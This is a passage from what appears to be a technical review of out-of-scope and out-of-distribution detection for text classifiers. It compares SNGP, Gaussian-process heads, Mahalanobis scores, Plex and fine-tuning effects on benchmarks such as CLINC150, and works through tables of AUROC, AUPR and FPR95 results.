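Oddly, the constraint helped most in BERT, where it covered the smallest part of the network, only the pooler. Tuning may explain this. Liu and colleagues list a single kernel amplitude for CLINC150. If they chose it for the full method and reused it for the model with only a GP head, that model was at a disadvantage, especially in calibration, which they found sensitive to the amplitude.

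### How strong was the baseline?

Most of SNGP's apparent advantage comes from comparing it with a weak plain BERT model. Podolskiy and colleagues (2021) tested a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order and uses no pretraining. Its softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 0.915 on CLINC150, higher than the 0.897 of Liu and colleagues' plain BERT, though its AUPR was lower, at 0.667.

Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2021) reported much better results for plain BERT in *Enhancing the Generalization for Intent Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection in SLU*. They fine-tuned it for three epochs, again with ten runs and no out-of-scope training data. Maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 0.950 and an AUPR of 0.846, and the entropy of the same probabilities reached 0.957 and 0.872. Compared with the maximum softmax probability results, SNGP's gain in AUROC falls from 0.072 to 0.019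 and its gain in AUPR from 0.123 to 0.034, about a quarter of the gains in the original comparison.

The length of training may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues report 40 epochs for SNGP and 150 for "the original BERT model", with twice the step size. If their plain classifier used that longer schedule, its confidence on the training data had many more epochs to rise towards 1, and its confidence on unfamiliar requests probably rose too.

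SNGP may also do better with less training. In TensorFlow's tutorial, one run of three epochs gave an AUPR of 0.902, above the 0.880 in the paper. That would put SNGP 0.056 ahead of Shen and colleagues' plain BERT. A single run from the developers' own software is weak evidence, but it suggests the true gain could be larger than a quarter of the original gain.

### Mahalanobis scores on unconstrained models

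Podolskiy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base as usual, computed the Mahalanobis score on its embeddings, and compared the result with the SNGP figures from the 2020 paper. Shen and colleagues ran the same kind of test with separate code.

| Encoder and score | Tested by | AUROC | AUPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, softmax | Liu and colleagues | 0.897 | 0.757 |
| BERT, softmax | Shen and colleagues | 0.950 | 0.846 |
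| BERT, SNGP | Liu and colleagues | 0.969 | 0.880 |
| BERT, Mahalanobis | Shen and colleagues | 0.969 | 0.882 |
| BERT, Mahalanobis | Podolskiy and colleagues | 0.973 | 0.886 |
| RoBERTa, softmax | Shen and colleagues | 0.952 | 0.865 |
| RoBERTa, softmax | Podolskiy and colleagues | 0.971 | 0.912 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | Shen and colleagues | 0.969 | 0.904 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | Podolskiy and colleagues | 0.984 | 0.945 |

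On this dataset, a BERT model can therefore match SNGP's published results without a GP head or spectral normalization. Two teams found this independently, so the result is fairly reliable.

The data do not support Podolskiy and colleagues' further claim that the Mahalanobis score outperforms SNGP. The two AUROCs differ by 0.004, while SNGP's varied by 0.010 between runs, and the figures come from different code and training schedules. Neither team trained an SNGP model, so nobody has compared the two methods here on the same fine-tuned encoder. Neither paper reports an SNGP result for RoBERTa, the model with the best figures in the table.

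The encoder can matter as much as the method. RoBERTa with an ordinary softmax scored 0.971 in Podolskiy and colleagues' tests, about the same as BERT with SNGP at 0.969. Shen and colleagues did not reproduce this result, reaching only 0.952 with RoBERTa and the same softmax scoring. That gap of 0.019 is as large as SNGP's advantage over a well-trained plain BERT, so differences of one or two hundredths between papers are weak evidence about which method is better.

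Comparisons within one team's code are more reliable, and the Mahalanobis score beat the maximum softmax probability in all three. In Shen and colleagues' tests, its AUPR was 0.036 higher for BERT, with FPR95 falling from 22.0% to 12.7%, and 0.039 higher for RoBERTa, with FPR95 falling from 22.4% to 11.8%. In Podolskiy and colleagues' test of RoBERTa, its AUPR was 0.033 higher and FPR95 fell from 12.5% to 7.3%. In each case, the Mahalanobis score let through a little over half as many out-of-scope requests as the maximum softmax probability did.

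An FPR95 of 7.3% still means many errors in use. If 100 of every 1,000 requests are out of scope, the detector would accept about 7 of them and reject 45 of the 900 supported requests, so about a third of its rejections would be mistakes.

Shen and colleagues improved on these scores without limiting distances. They summed Mahalanobis scores from several layers and changed the classifier's last layer to divide the class logits by a learned number during training, to reduce overconfidence. They left out this division when computing the softmax-based detection scores. With both changes, BERT reached 0.978 and 0.916, and RoBERTa reached 0.982 and 0.930.

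Combining the two approaches by computing the Mahalanobis score on SNGP's embeddings worked badly on images. When Liu and colleagues used the score to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.891 with an ordinary network's embeddings and 0.742 with SNGP's. They suggest that models with a GP head keep background features that interfere with the score. With the relative Mahalanobis score, which is meant to cancel such features, the AUROC with SNGP's embeddings rose to 0.899. Liu and colleagues did not report this test for text.

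Podolskiy and colleagues also tested on ROSTD and SNIPS. ROSTD has 12 intents, and its unknown requests are mostly subjective, vague or overemotional. RoBERTa's AUROC there was 0.993 with softmax and 0.998 with the Mahalanobis score, which leaves little room to compare methods. SNIPS has only seven intents and no out-of-scope requests, so they repeatedly held out some intents as unknown. The average AUROC was 0.953 with softmax and 0.976 with the Mahalanobis score, but the results varied greatly with the choice of intents. FPR95 for the Mahalanobis score averaged 11.2%, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points.

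The Mahalanobis score also needs suitable embeddings. With a small convolutional network in place of RoBERTa, the score did worse than softmax on SNIPS (0.871 versus 0.937).

### An independent test of SNGP

In *Improving Dialogue Intent Classification Performance with Uncertainty Quantification based OOD Detection* (2022), Shin, Lee and colleagues tested SNGP on their own dialogue system. They replaced the output layer of a Korean BERT model and trained it on 2,789 sentences in eight classes, including one for garbled speech-recognition output. The test set had 362 supported sentences and 1,239 unknown ones taken from collections of general questions.

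SNGP raised the AUROC from 0.891 to 0.909. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant, reached 0.897. SNGP's gain of about 0.02 is close to the gain that remains on CLINC150 when SNGP is compared with a well-trained plain BERT. Accuracy on supported sentences stayed at 92.5%.

Their FPR95 fell from 33.4% to 29.3%, but these figures seem to measure something other than what the paper describes. All the reported values correspond to whole numbers of sentences out of 362, the number of supported sentences, and not out of 1,239. They appear to be the share of supported sentences rejected when the detector catches 95% of the unknown ones. If so, SNGP reduced false rejections from 121 sentences to 106. Without repeated runs, this improvement of 15 sentences could be partly due to chance.

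Shin and colleagues then added 8,000 unsupported sentences from casual conversations to the training data, labelled as unknown. These came from a different source than the unknown test sentences. SNGP's AUROC rose to 0.939 and the plain model's to 0.911, so combining SNGP with the added data worked better than either alone. But accuracy on supported sentences fell to 87.3% for SNGP and 85.4% for the plain model.

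### Unknown intents close to known ones

Many of the worst errors that Podolskiy and colleagues found on CLINC150 were labeling mistakes. For example, the dataset marks "give me the weather forecast for today" as out of scope even though weather is one of its intents, so a detector that correctly accepts the request loses points. Once scores are as high as 0.98, such mistakes limit how much further improvement the benchmark can show.

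Other errors involved requests that closely resemble a supported intent. CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages but none for reading them, and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message". The wording doesn't show that the request is out of scope, because scope depends on which functions the developer built. The training examples cover only those functions, so a distance score can catch the request only if requests to read messages lie far enough from requests to send them in the embedding space.

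Few of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests relate to any one service. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) checked 100 of them and found only four related to banking and none to credit cards. They built harder tests by holding out intents from the same domain as the known ones. They held out five of CLINC150's 15 banking intents, choosing ones that resembled the rest. For example, they held out questions about a bill's due date but kept questions about its balance. They also held out 27 intents at random from BANKING77, a collection of bank customers' questions with 77 intents.

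The table gives their results for RoBERTa trained on ten examples per intent, with a threshold on the maximum softmax probability. They set the threshold separately for each kind of unknown request. Rejecting a supported request counts as an error in the accuracy figures.

| Known intents | Unknown requests | Accuracy on known | Unknown caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 in CLINC150 banking | Unrelated | 89.2% | 95.6% |
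| 10 in CLINC150 banking | 5 other banking intents | 76.6% | 86.4% |
| 50 in BANKING77 | Unrelated | 70.3% | 94.0% |
| 50 in BANKING77 | 27 other banking intents | 59.7% | 79.1% |

When unknown requests came from the same domain as the supported ones, the classifier caught fewer of them and also handled fewer supported requests correctly. More training data did not remove the problem, and RoBERTa became more confident on the held-out banking intents when trained on the full training set.

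Shared keywords explain only part of the confusion. When Zhang and colleagues masked the five words most often shared by each confused pair of intents, the model still made most of the same mistakes. For example, it assigned a question about when to pay a water bill to the intent for bill balances with 84% confidence, even with "bill", "pay", "need", "know" and "due" hidden.

They tested neither a Mahalanobis score nor a GP head, so these results do not show whether distance methods cope better. Training methods that pull examples of the same intent together and push others apart brought no promising improvement. Podolskiy and colleagues likewise say that the greatest challenge for the Mahalanobis score is distinguishing unknown requests from similar known ones.

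### Small encoders and large language models since 2025

Distance methods are still in use. In *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*, Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) computed distances on a sentence encoder that they did not fine-tune. The encoder has 22 million parameters, a fifth as many as BERT-base. They divided each intent's training examples into two clusters, because users can phrase the same request in quite different ways. Each cluster has a centre and a radius.

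1. Rescale the new request's embedding to length 1.
2. Measure its Mahalanobis distance to every cluster centre, using the cluster's own variance in each coordinate and ignoring correlations.
3. Divide each distance by that cluster's radius, which is the average distance of its training examples plus λ standard deviations.
4. Accept the request if the smallest ratio is at most 1.

Xu and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for CLINC150 and to 1 for the other datasets. If distances within a cluster are roughly normal, a λ of 0.5 leaves about 31% of the cluster's training examples outside its boundary, and a λ of 1 leaves 16%. Some of these still pass because they fall inside a neighbouring cluster. A filter this strict could frustrate users if most of their requests are supported.

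They tested the method with held-out intents on CLINC150, Banking77 and StackOverflow, a set of programming questions in 20 classes. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for out-of-scope requests. The method scored highest in every setting, beating the other methods by 0.85% to 17.12%. The other methods date from 2016 to 2023 and do not include SNGP or a large language model.

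All methods had a lower F1 when more of the intents were known. Xu and colleagues attribute this to greater overlap in meaning between known and unknown requests, but F1 would also fall simply because fewer of the test requests are unknown. If all intents are equally common and a quarter are known, three quarters of the test requests are unknown, and a detector that rejects every request has an F1 of 0.86. If three quarters are known, the same detector has an F1 of 0.40. Comparisons between methods are valid within one setting, but a lower F1 in another setting does not by itself show that detection became harder.

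Large language models can instead use a description of what the system supports. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) tested Mixtral 8×7B, Llama 3 70B and a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 without giving them any training examples. The prompt listed the possible intents, defined an out-of-scope label and included the preceding conversation. The model answered with an intent or the out-of-scope label. Much stronger models have been released since.

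This approach suits near misses such as the text-message request, because the developer can write that the system sends messages but does not read them. An encoder with a distance score has to infer that boundary from examples. But with only a label and no graded score, the developer cannot adjust a threshold or compute an AUROC to compare with the figures above.

Running a large model on every request also takes a lot of computation, so some systems use one only for doubtful cases. Xu and colleagues describe a 2024 design by Arora and colleagues in which a small sentence encoder handles most requests and passes uncertain ones to a large model. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) likewise uses uncertainty to decide which requests to pass on. Such systems still depend heavily on the small model's uncertainty estimate, because the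 large model never receives an unfamiliar request to which the small model assigns high confidence.

A large model can also help before deployment by generating out-of-scope requests to train a smaller detector. Xu and colleagues describe Chen and Wang (2025) as using this method. Generating the requests addresses a problem Larson and colleagues had when building CLINC150, where out-of-scope examples improved detection but took expert effort to collect.

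## What happens when Gaussian-process heads are put on larger pretrained models?

The SNGP results on intent classification used BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters. In *PLEX*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) put the same kind of GP head on pretrained models of up to 880 million parameters. They used T5, a Google model family that reads text and writes its answer as text, and Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them like tokens.

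The resulting systems, T5-Plex and ViT-Plex, each make two changes to the pretrained model. The first is BatchEnsemble, which replaces several separately trained networks with an ensemble that needs far fewer parameters. All members share one weight matrix, and each member scales the matrix's entries by its own row and column factors. For a 768 by 768 matrix, each member adds 1,536 parameters instead of 589,824. Tran and colleagues apply BatchEnsemble to the last two residual blocks. The second change is a new output layer, which is a GP head for text and a heteroscedastic head for images. The heteroscedastic head learns how noisy the labels are for each input.

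They tested the models on 40 datasets, covering calibration, accuracy under distribution shift and detection of unknown classes, among other things. They wanted one model to do well on every task without a score designed for each, so their main results on unknown classes use simple scores such as the maximum softmax probability.

### Plex keeps the GP head and drops spectral normalization

Tran and colleagues left out spectral normalization, which BERT-SNGP had kept only on the pooler, because "the pretrained embedding has already provided a semantic-distance-aware representation". None of the variants they compare includes it, so their results can't show what it would have added.

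They also found that on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, using the GP head only in fine-tuning worked about as well as using it in both pretraining and fine-tuning. But BatchEnsemble did better when used in both stages. For T5, they added the GP head and BatchEnsemble only at fine-tuning, to save computation.

Their formula for the variance differs from the one for SNGP in a way that matters for novelty detection:

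variance = φᵀ (I + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ

Tran and colleagues omit the weights p(1 − p), which removes the problem that confident examples barely count. They don't compare the weighted and unweighted versions, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### What the GP head added on text

The most relevant test is NaLUE, which Tran and colleagues assembled from CLINC150, BANKING77 and a third collection of requests. It has more than 50,000 requests and about 260 intents. The model writes three tokens for each request, naming its broad area, its domain and its intent, and the uncertainty score is the average entropy of the three predictions. One set of unknown requests comes from CLINC150's out-of-scope examples. For the other, they held out a fifth of the intents in every domain. These are the results for the 250-million-parameter T5:

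| Model | Unrelated requests, AUROC | AUPR | Held-out intents, AUROC | AUPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain T5 | 0.987 | 0.941 | 0.877 | 0.535 |
| GP head | 0.997 | 0.987 | 0.884 | 0.554 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.909 | 0.627 |
| BatchEnsemble and GP head (T5-Plex) | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.890 | 0.543 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.616 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.991 | 0.955 | 0.884 | 0.558 |
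| Deep ensemble with GP heads | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.916 | 0.625 |

The GP head clearly helps plain T5 detect unrelated requests, but on held-out intents it raises AUROC by only 0.007. One would expect this from a distance-based head, since a held-out banking intent lies close to the banking intents in the training data. Adding the head to a deep ensemble also helps, but the ensemble takes about ten times the compute of a single model. Adding it to BatchEnsemble makes detection worse, and AUPR on held-out intents falls from 0.627 to 0.543. Tran and colleagues don't report variation between runs for these figures, so the smallest differences may be noise.

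The results on errors are just as uneven. In one test, the model passes its least certain cases to a person who always answers correctly, and the score measures how well the two do together. The GP head raised this score from 0.811 to 0.842 on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. It lowered the score from 0.860 to 0.855 on toxic comments from news sites, and from 0.862 to 0.828 on the rarest NaLUE intents, although accuracy on those intents did not fall. One possible reason for the NaLUE drop is that the head assigns high uncertainty to rare requests in general, including those the model gets right.

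T5-Plex still had the best average rank over all 54 language measures, and it improved the most with model size. On held-out intents, the mean of AUROC and AUPR rose from 0.689 for the smallest T5-Plex to 0.781 for the largest, while plain T5's fell from 0.710 to 0.692. But the detailed results for the largest size cover only plain T5, Monte Carlo dropout and the full T5-Plex, so they don't separate the GP head's contribution from BatchEnsemble's.

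It isn't clear why BatchEnsemble works so well here either. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding by Zamyatin and colleagues that its members compute nearly the same function and detect OOD inputs poorly. If that also holds for T5, disagreement between members can't be causing the gain on NaLUE.

### On images, the head made almost no difference

In Tran and colleagues' image experiments, adding a GP head during fine-tuning changed the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability by at most 0.004 on each of five dataset pairs. They also measured accuracy on scans of diabetic eyes after rejecting the most uncertain cases, and the model with a GP head scored 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points lower than the plain one in all four comparisons.

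Changing the novelty score improved detection more than changing the model did. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unknown, the plain Vision Transformer's AUROC was 0.929 with the maximum softmax probability and 0.982 with the Mahalanobis score. The full ViT-Plex, which is trained more elaborately, reached 0.954 with the maximum softmax probability. The GP head slightly lowered the Mahalanobis result, to 0.975. Tran and colleagues recommend Mahalanobis scores for the best detection, though these require more computation as the number of classes grows.

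Detection of unknown classes also correlated closely with pretraining quality, as measured by the models' loss on held-out pretraining data (correlation magnitude 0.99).

### Adding label noise to SNGP

A GP head describes uncertainty that comes from missing data. It has no separate term for inputs whose labels are unreliable, such as photographs of two dog breeds that annotators often confuse. Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, combined the GP head with a heteroscedastic one. In their model, HetSNGP, a label arises in three steps:

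1. The Gaussian process gives each class a value f, which is uncertain far from the training data.
2. The model adds noise to these values to get u. A small network predicts the covariance of the noise from the embedding.
3. The label is the class with the largest u.

The covariance lets the noise affect pairs of classes differently. Suppose two breeds have values 2 apart, each with a noise variance of 4. If their noise has a covariance of −3, the difference between them has a variance of 4 + 4 + 6 = 14, and the noise reverses their order about 30% of the time. With a covariance of +3, the variance is 2 and the order reverses only about 8% of the time. SNGP can't distinguish these cases because its classes share a single variance.

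A full covariance matrix for the 21,843 classes of ImageNet-21k would have 477 million entries for every input, so Fortuin and colleagues build the covariance from a narrow matrix plus a diagonal. In the version with the fewest parameters, all inputs share one narrow matrix, and the network predicts the diagonal and one scaling factor per class for that matrix.

They report that HetSNGP generally matches SNGP on OOD inputs and the heteroscedastic model on familiar ones. It beat both on some harder image sets, including corrupted versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They don't expect it to help on every task, because some tasks have no label noise that varies with the input. The T5 results give some reason for caution about text, since a heteroscedastic head alone lowered the AUROC on NaLUE's held-out intents from 0.877 to 0.854.

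### Do the estimates transfer to new data?

Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) tested in *URL* whether uncertainty estimates transfer to unseen data the way pretrained embeddings do. They trained eleven methods, including SNGP, on ImageNet and applied them without further training to photographs of bird species, car models and products.

Because the new photographs belong to classes the models weren't trained to predict, the benchmark checks embeddings instead of predicted labels. It counts a photograph's embedding as correct if the nearest other embedding comes from a photograph of the same class. The score is the AUROC for using uncertainty to separate incorrect embeddings from correct ones.

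The best method averaged 0.569, so SNGP averaged at most that, which is not far above guessing. A model trained on the new classes themselves reached 0.68. But Kirchhof and colleagues note that SNGP and a network trained to predict its own loss, the two methods they class as modelling the variance directly, seemed to have a slight advantage on Vision Transformers. The loss predictor was the stronger of the two.

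This is a hard test for a distance-aware method. If every bird photograph lies far from the training data, the GP variance is near its maximum for all of them and can't rank them. A method can score low here and still be good at OOD detection, which means separating the birds from ImageNet photographs. But a low score does mean that a GP head trained on one task can't be relied on to judge individual inputs from another.

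### SNGP in the reviews and benchmarks of 2026

Gillis and Trappenberg, relying on the paper by SNGP's developers, call SNGP one of the strongest single-model methods and write that it matches a deep ensemble. SNGP did much worse in an independent comparison by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), who built *probly*, a software library for uncertainty methods, and used it to compare more than twenty of them on images.

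| Test | Plain network | SNGP | DDU | Deep ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, accuracy with rejection | 0.927 | 0.892 | 0.928 | 0.935 |
| ImageNet, similar OOD images | 0.777 | 0.752 | 0.681 | 0.783 |
| ImageNet, dissimilar OOD images | 0.779 | 0.767 | 0.798 | 0.820 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy with rejection | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10, similar OOD images | 0.872 | 0.847 | 0.899 | 0.901 |
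| CIFAR-10, dissimilar OOD images | 0.912 | 0.884 | 0.935 | 0.928 |

The first row for each dataset gives the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of inputs rejected, and the other rows give AUROCs. SNGP scored below the plain network in all six rows. On ImageNet, it ranked 21st, 15th and 16th of 24 models on the three measures.

Some of this may be due to the settings. Hofman and colleagues used a ridge of 1. If the precision matrix has the usual p(1 − p) weights, the variance at that setting barely distinguishes well-learned training data from regions with no data. They don't mention tuning the kernel amplitude, which SNGP's developers chose on held-out data. On ImageNet they also fine-tuned a pretrained network for 20 epochs, and capping the spectral norm of existing weights can disturb what the network has learned.

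The uncertainty score also differs. SNGP's developers used the maximum softmax probability, while Hofman and colleagues drew 100 samples of the logits and measured only how much the resulting predictions disagreed. When they replaced their entropy-based measure of disagreement with one that registers only changes in the top class, SNGP's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 fell from 0.847 to 0.563, because the samples rarely differed in their top class.

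SNGP probably failed to train in their active-learning tests, where the model chooses which examples people should label next. On a dataset of handwritten letters, SNGP averaged 0.286 accuracy when it chose examples by epistemic uncertainty, while a plain network trained on randomly chosen examples averaged 0.934. By the last round, the model had labels for 11,000 of the 16,000 training examples, so a poor choice of examples can't explain such a large gap. The test also used a simple network without the skip connections that SNGP's theory requires.

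The benchmark is good evidence that SNGP, with settings close to the published ones, doesn't reliably improve on a plain network. It is weaker evidence about a carefully tuned SNGP, and it includes no SNGP results for language models. For language models, the library offers methods that sample several answers to a question and measure how much their meanings vary.

### From a list of labels to a whole vocabulary

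T5-Plex generates its answers as text, but in these tests the answers were short labels. When a model generates free-form text, it selects each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, which creates several difficulties for SNGP.

Fine-tuning a classifier already involves adding a new output layer, so using a GP head doesn't discard any pretrained output weights. In a generative model, the output layer has learned during pretraining which tokens to predict from which embeddings. Those weights don't fit a GP head that uses random cosine features of the embedding, so the developer would have to train the new output layer from scratch.

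With 2,048 random features, a covariance matrix takes up about 17 megabytes, so storing a separate one for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would take about 840 gigabytes. Sharing a single matrix across all tokens solves the storage problem, but the mean-field correction then can't change which token is most likely. A model that always writes the most likely token would therefore produce the same text with or without the correction.

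The precision matrix of a Gaussian-process head is a sum over training examples, computed with the final or nearly final weights. The fine-tuning data is a more practical reference set for this sum than the pretraining data, which people who download a model usually lack. Even if they had it, that much text would probably leave few feature directions empty enough for a novel input to stand out. In the unweighted formula, the average variance over N training examples is at most D/N, where D is the number of features. With 2,048 features, this limit is 0.14 for 15,000 requests and 0.000000002 for a trillion tokens.

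**Spectral normalization.** Capping the layers of a pretrained model changes what they compute, and dot-product attention would still have no useful bound.

A Bayesian last layer avoids the first of these problems because it keeps the trained output weights. As Gillis and Trappenberg explain, one can apply a Laplace approximation to the last layer after training. It works as in SNGP but uses the embeddings themselves in place of random cosines. Its behaviour far from the data is different, though. If an embedding moves outward along a straight line from the origin, a logit difference grows in proportion to the distance t, as tm, and its variance grows as t²v. The corrected difference is

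tm / √(1 + (π/8) t²v)

which levels off at m / √(πv/8). For two classes with m = 2 and v = 1, the limit is 3.19, a confidence of 96%. An ordinary output layer would approach 100%, and a GP head would return to about 50%. This may be part of the reason that Gillis and Trappenberg rate the method low for OOD detection.

The same approximation can cover weights deeper in the network. Low-rank adapters, a common way to fine-tune large models, leave the original weights fixed and train small additional matrices. Treating the model as linear in the adapter weights gives a logit variance of gᵀA⁻¹g, where g is the logit's gradient with respect to those weights. This is also a squared Mahalanobis distance from the origin, but it is computed on gradients instead of embeddings. Two texts count as similar if a change to the adapters would affect their outputs in similar ways. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096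 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 weights, and their full covariance has 4.3 billion entries, so the method needs a further approximation of A.

Reward models suit a GP or Bayesian last layer better. A reward model gives an answer a single score and usually learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. It has one output and a limited set of comparisons, which the developer can revisit. If δ is the difference between the feature vectors of the two answers, the precision matrix is

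A = sI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) δᵢδᵢᵀ

and the variance of the difference between two scores is δᵀA⁻¹δ. The weights p(1 − p) do less damage here, because people often disagree about which answer is better. A prediction of 70% still has a weight of 0.21.

The uncertainty of a single score is harder to interpret. Anything two answers share, such as the topic of the prompt, cancels in δ, so the comparisons provide no information about it. A single answer's score can therefore have a high variance even if the training data contains thousands of comparisons on its topic. The variance of the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt doesn't have this problem.

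## Does pretraining make explicit distance constraints unnecessary?

Tran and colleagues left spectral normalization out of Plex because they thought pretraining had already done its job. A model that has learned to predict words in a huge body of text, the argument goes, has learned which texts are alike, so its embeddings keep useful distances without any Lipschitz bound. Spelled out, the claim has three parts:

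- Pretrained embeddings place unfamiliar texts far from the reference set.
- They still do so after fine-tuning.
- A constraint such as spectral normalization adds nothing further.

The evidence only partly supports the claim that pretraining makes explicit distance constraints unnecessary. Without fine-tuning, pretrained models recognize texts from another source almost perfectly, but the smaller ones are poor at recognizing new topics from the same source. Ordinary fine-tuning makes them worse at recognizing new sources and better at recognizing new topics. It is harder to tell whether a constraint would still help, because the SNGP experiments on text varied the constraint but not the pretraining.

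Liu and colleagues, who developed SNGP, make a weaker claim. They list pretraining, contrastive learning and data augmentation as other ways to teach a network meaningful distances, and conclude that the benefits of these methods and of SNGP "do not conflict". Their most relevant test used augmentation, in which the network also trains on altered copies of each picture. If augmentation made the distance constraint redundant, spectral normalization should help less with augmentation than without it. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, spectral normalization raised the AUROC of a network with a GP head by 0.011 without augmentation and by 0.015 with it. Both gains are smaller than the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence either way, and the test did not include a pretrained model.

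### The origin of the claim

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared BERT and its relatives with older language models. They trained each model to label short film-review excerpts from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative, then used the maximum softmax probability to detect texts from five unrelated collections, including newsgroup posts and photo captions. The table gives averages over the five collections. A false alarm is an SST-2 review that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD texts, so the measure is the reverse of FPR95.

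| Model | AUROC | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bag of words | 0.542 | 88.4% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) on word2vec word vectors | 0.493 | 92.2% |
| Convolutional network on GloVe word vectors | 0.725 | 63.1% |
| BERT-base | 0.881 | 33.0% |
| BERT-large | 0.884 | 30.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.887 | 43.0% |

The bag-of-words model had an AUROC of 0.17 on newsgroup posts, meaning it was usually more confident about posts on motorcycles and computer hardware than about film reviews.

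These results are only indirect evidence about distances, since Hendrycks and colleagues measured the confidence of an ordinary softmax layer after fine-tuning. They also did not compare pretraining with no pretraining, because the word vectors in the older models came from large corpora too. GloVe's corpus had about 840 billion tokens and BERT's had 3 billion, so the amount of text cannot explain the difference. They argue that higher accuracy is not a good explanation either, because more accurate models do not reliably handle unfamiliar data better. They suggest that diverse pretraining data and the task of predicting text from text may each explain part of the difference. However, RoBERTa raised more false alarms than BERT even though its data was more diverse.

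In a reply titled *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) report that pretrained transformers performed worse than older models with noisy data. Handling noisy data is a different problem from detecting unfamiliar text.

### RoBERTa, frozen and fine-tuned

In 2023 Uppaal and colleagues tested the distances directly. They took RoBERTa-base either frozen, meaning exactly as pretraining left it, or after ten epochs of fine-tuning by one of three methods:

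- **Cross-entropy** is the usual classification loss.
- **Task-adaptive pretraining** first continues the prediction of masked words for three epochs on the texts of the task, then uses cross-entropy.
- **Supervised contrastive learning** adds a term to cross-entropy that pulls texts of the same class together and pushes other classes away.

The table gives FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score for all nine pairs of datasets.

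| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Frozen | Cross-entropy | Task-adaptive | Contrastive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newsgroup posts | Film-review excerpts (SST-2) | 0% | 8.7% | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 15.6% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs (RTE) | 0% | 28.5% | 35.2% | 24.8% |
| Newsgroup posts | Full-length film reviews (IMDB) | 1.2% | 20.6% | 15.9% | 15.0% |
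| Newsgroup posts | Photo captions | 0% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 20.1% |
| Newsgroup posts | News items | 0% | 23.4% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | Out-of-scope requests (CLINC150) | 0% | 18.9% | 21.3% | 23.0% |
| Full-length film reviews | Film-review excerpts | 0.4% | 61.8% | 68.3% | 80.0% |
| News items on some topics | News items on other topics | 93.9% | 46.7% | 50.2% | 46.7% |

The frozen model did best in all eight comparisons between sources, mostly with no errors at this threshold. It did poorly on unseen news topics, with an AUROC of 0.550 using the Mahalanobis score and 0.816 using the nearest-neighbour score. Cross-entropy training raised these to 0.877 and 0.925. The cross-entropy and contrastive results for news agree to three decimals on all eight reported measures, which looks like a copying error. The conclusion doesn't depend on these results, because task-adaptive training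 also beat the frozen model on news. Even the fine-tuned models accepted nearly half the news items on unseen topics.

The geometry of the embeddings explains both outcomes. Uppaal and colleagues measured the average angle between class means and the average angle between a text's embedding and its class mean. They measured the fine-tuned model after one epoch of training with cross-entropy loss.

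| Familiar texts | Model | Between class means | From a text to its class mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newsgroup posts | Frozen | 1.5° | 4.3° |
| Newsgroup posts | Fine-tuned | 91.0° | 19.6° |
| News items | Frozen | 3.1° | 9.2° |
| News items | Fine-tuned | 88.7° | 33.9° |

In the frozen model, the topic centres of the newsgroup posts are closer to one another than a typical post is to the centre of its own topic. All the posts therefore form one tight cluster, and texts from another source form a cluster elsewhere, which makes the sources easy to separate. Fine-tuning splits the single cluster into one per topic, at roughly right angles to one another, and spreads each topic's posts much more widely than before. A sentence pair from RTE belongs to none of these topics, so the fine-tuned model places it between the ones it most resembles, where it is harder to tell from an atypical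 post.

For news, the frozen model put known and unseen topics in the same cluster, and their average angles to the nearest class mean differed by only 0.14°. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the difference was 12.2°, because learning to separate the known topics also moved many of the unseen topics away from them. Fine-tuning also helped BERT in Ren and colleagues' tests on CLINC150, where most unknown requests resemble the known ones in style.

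The nearest-neighbour results fit this account. With fine-tuned models, detection got worse once k reached the class size of 400 to 600 posts, because the k-th neighbour of a familiar post then lay in another class. A large k worsened detection only slightly with the frozen model, whose embeddings do not form separate class clusters.

This complicates the case for preserving distances. A constraint tight enough to keep the frozen model's geometry through fine-tuning would preserve its strength at detecting text from new sources, but also its weakness at detecting new topics. An intent classifier usually needs to detect new topics more, because the requests most likely to mislead it come from the same users, in the same style, as the ones it supports.

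### Detection falls as accuracy rises

Detection between sources starts to worsen early in fine-tuning. Uppaal and colleagues recorded accuracy and FPR95 after every epoch. The table again uses the Mahalanobis score.

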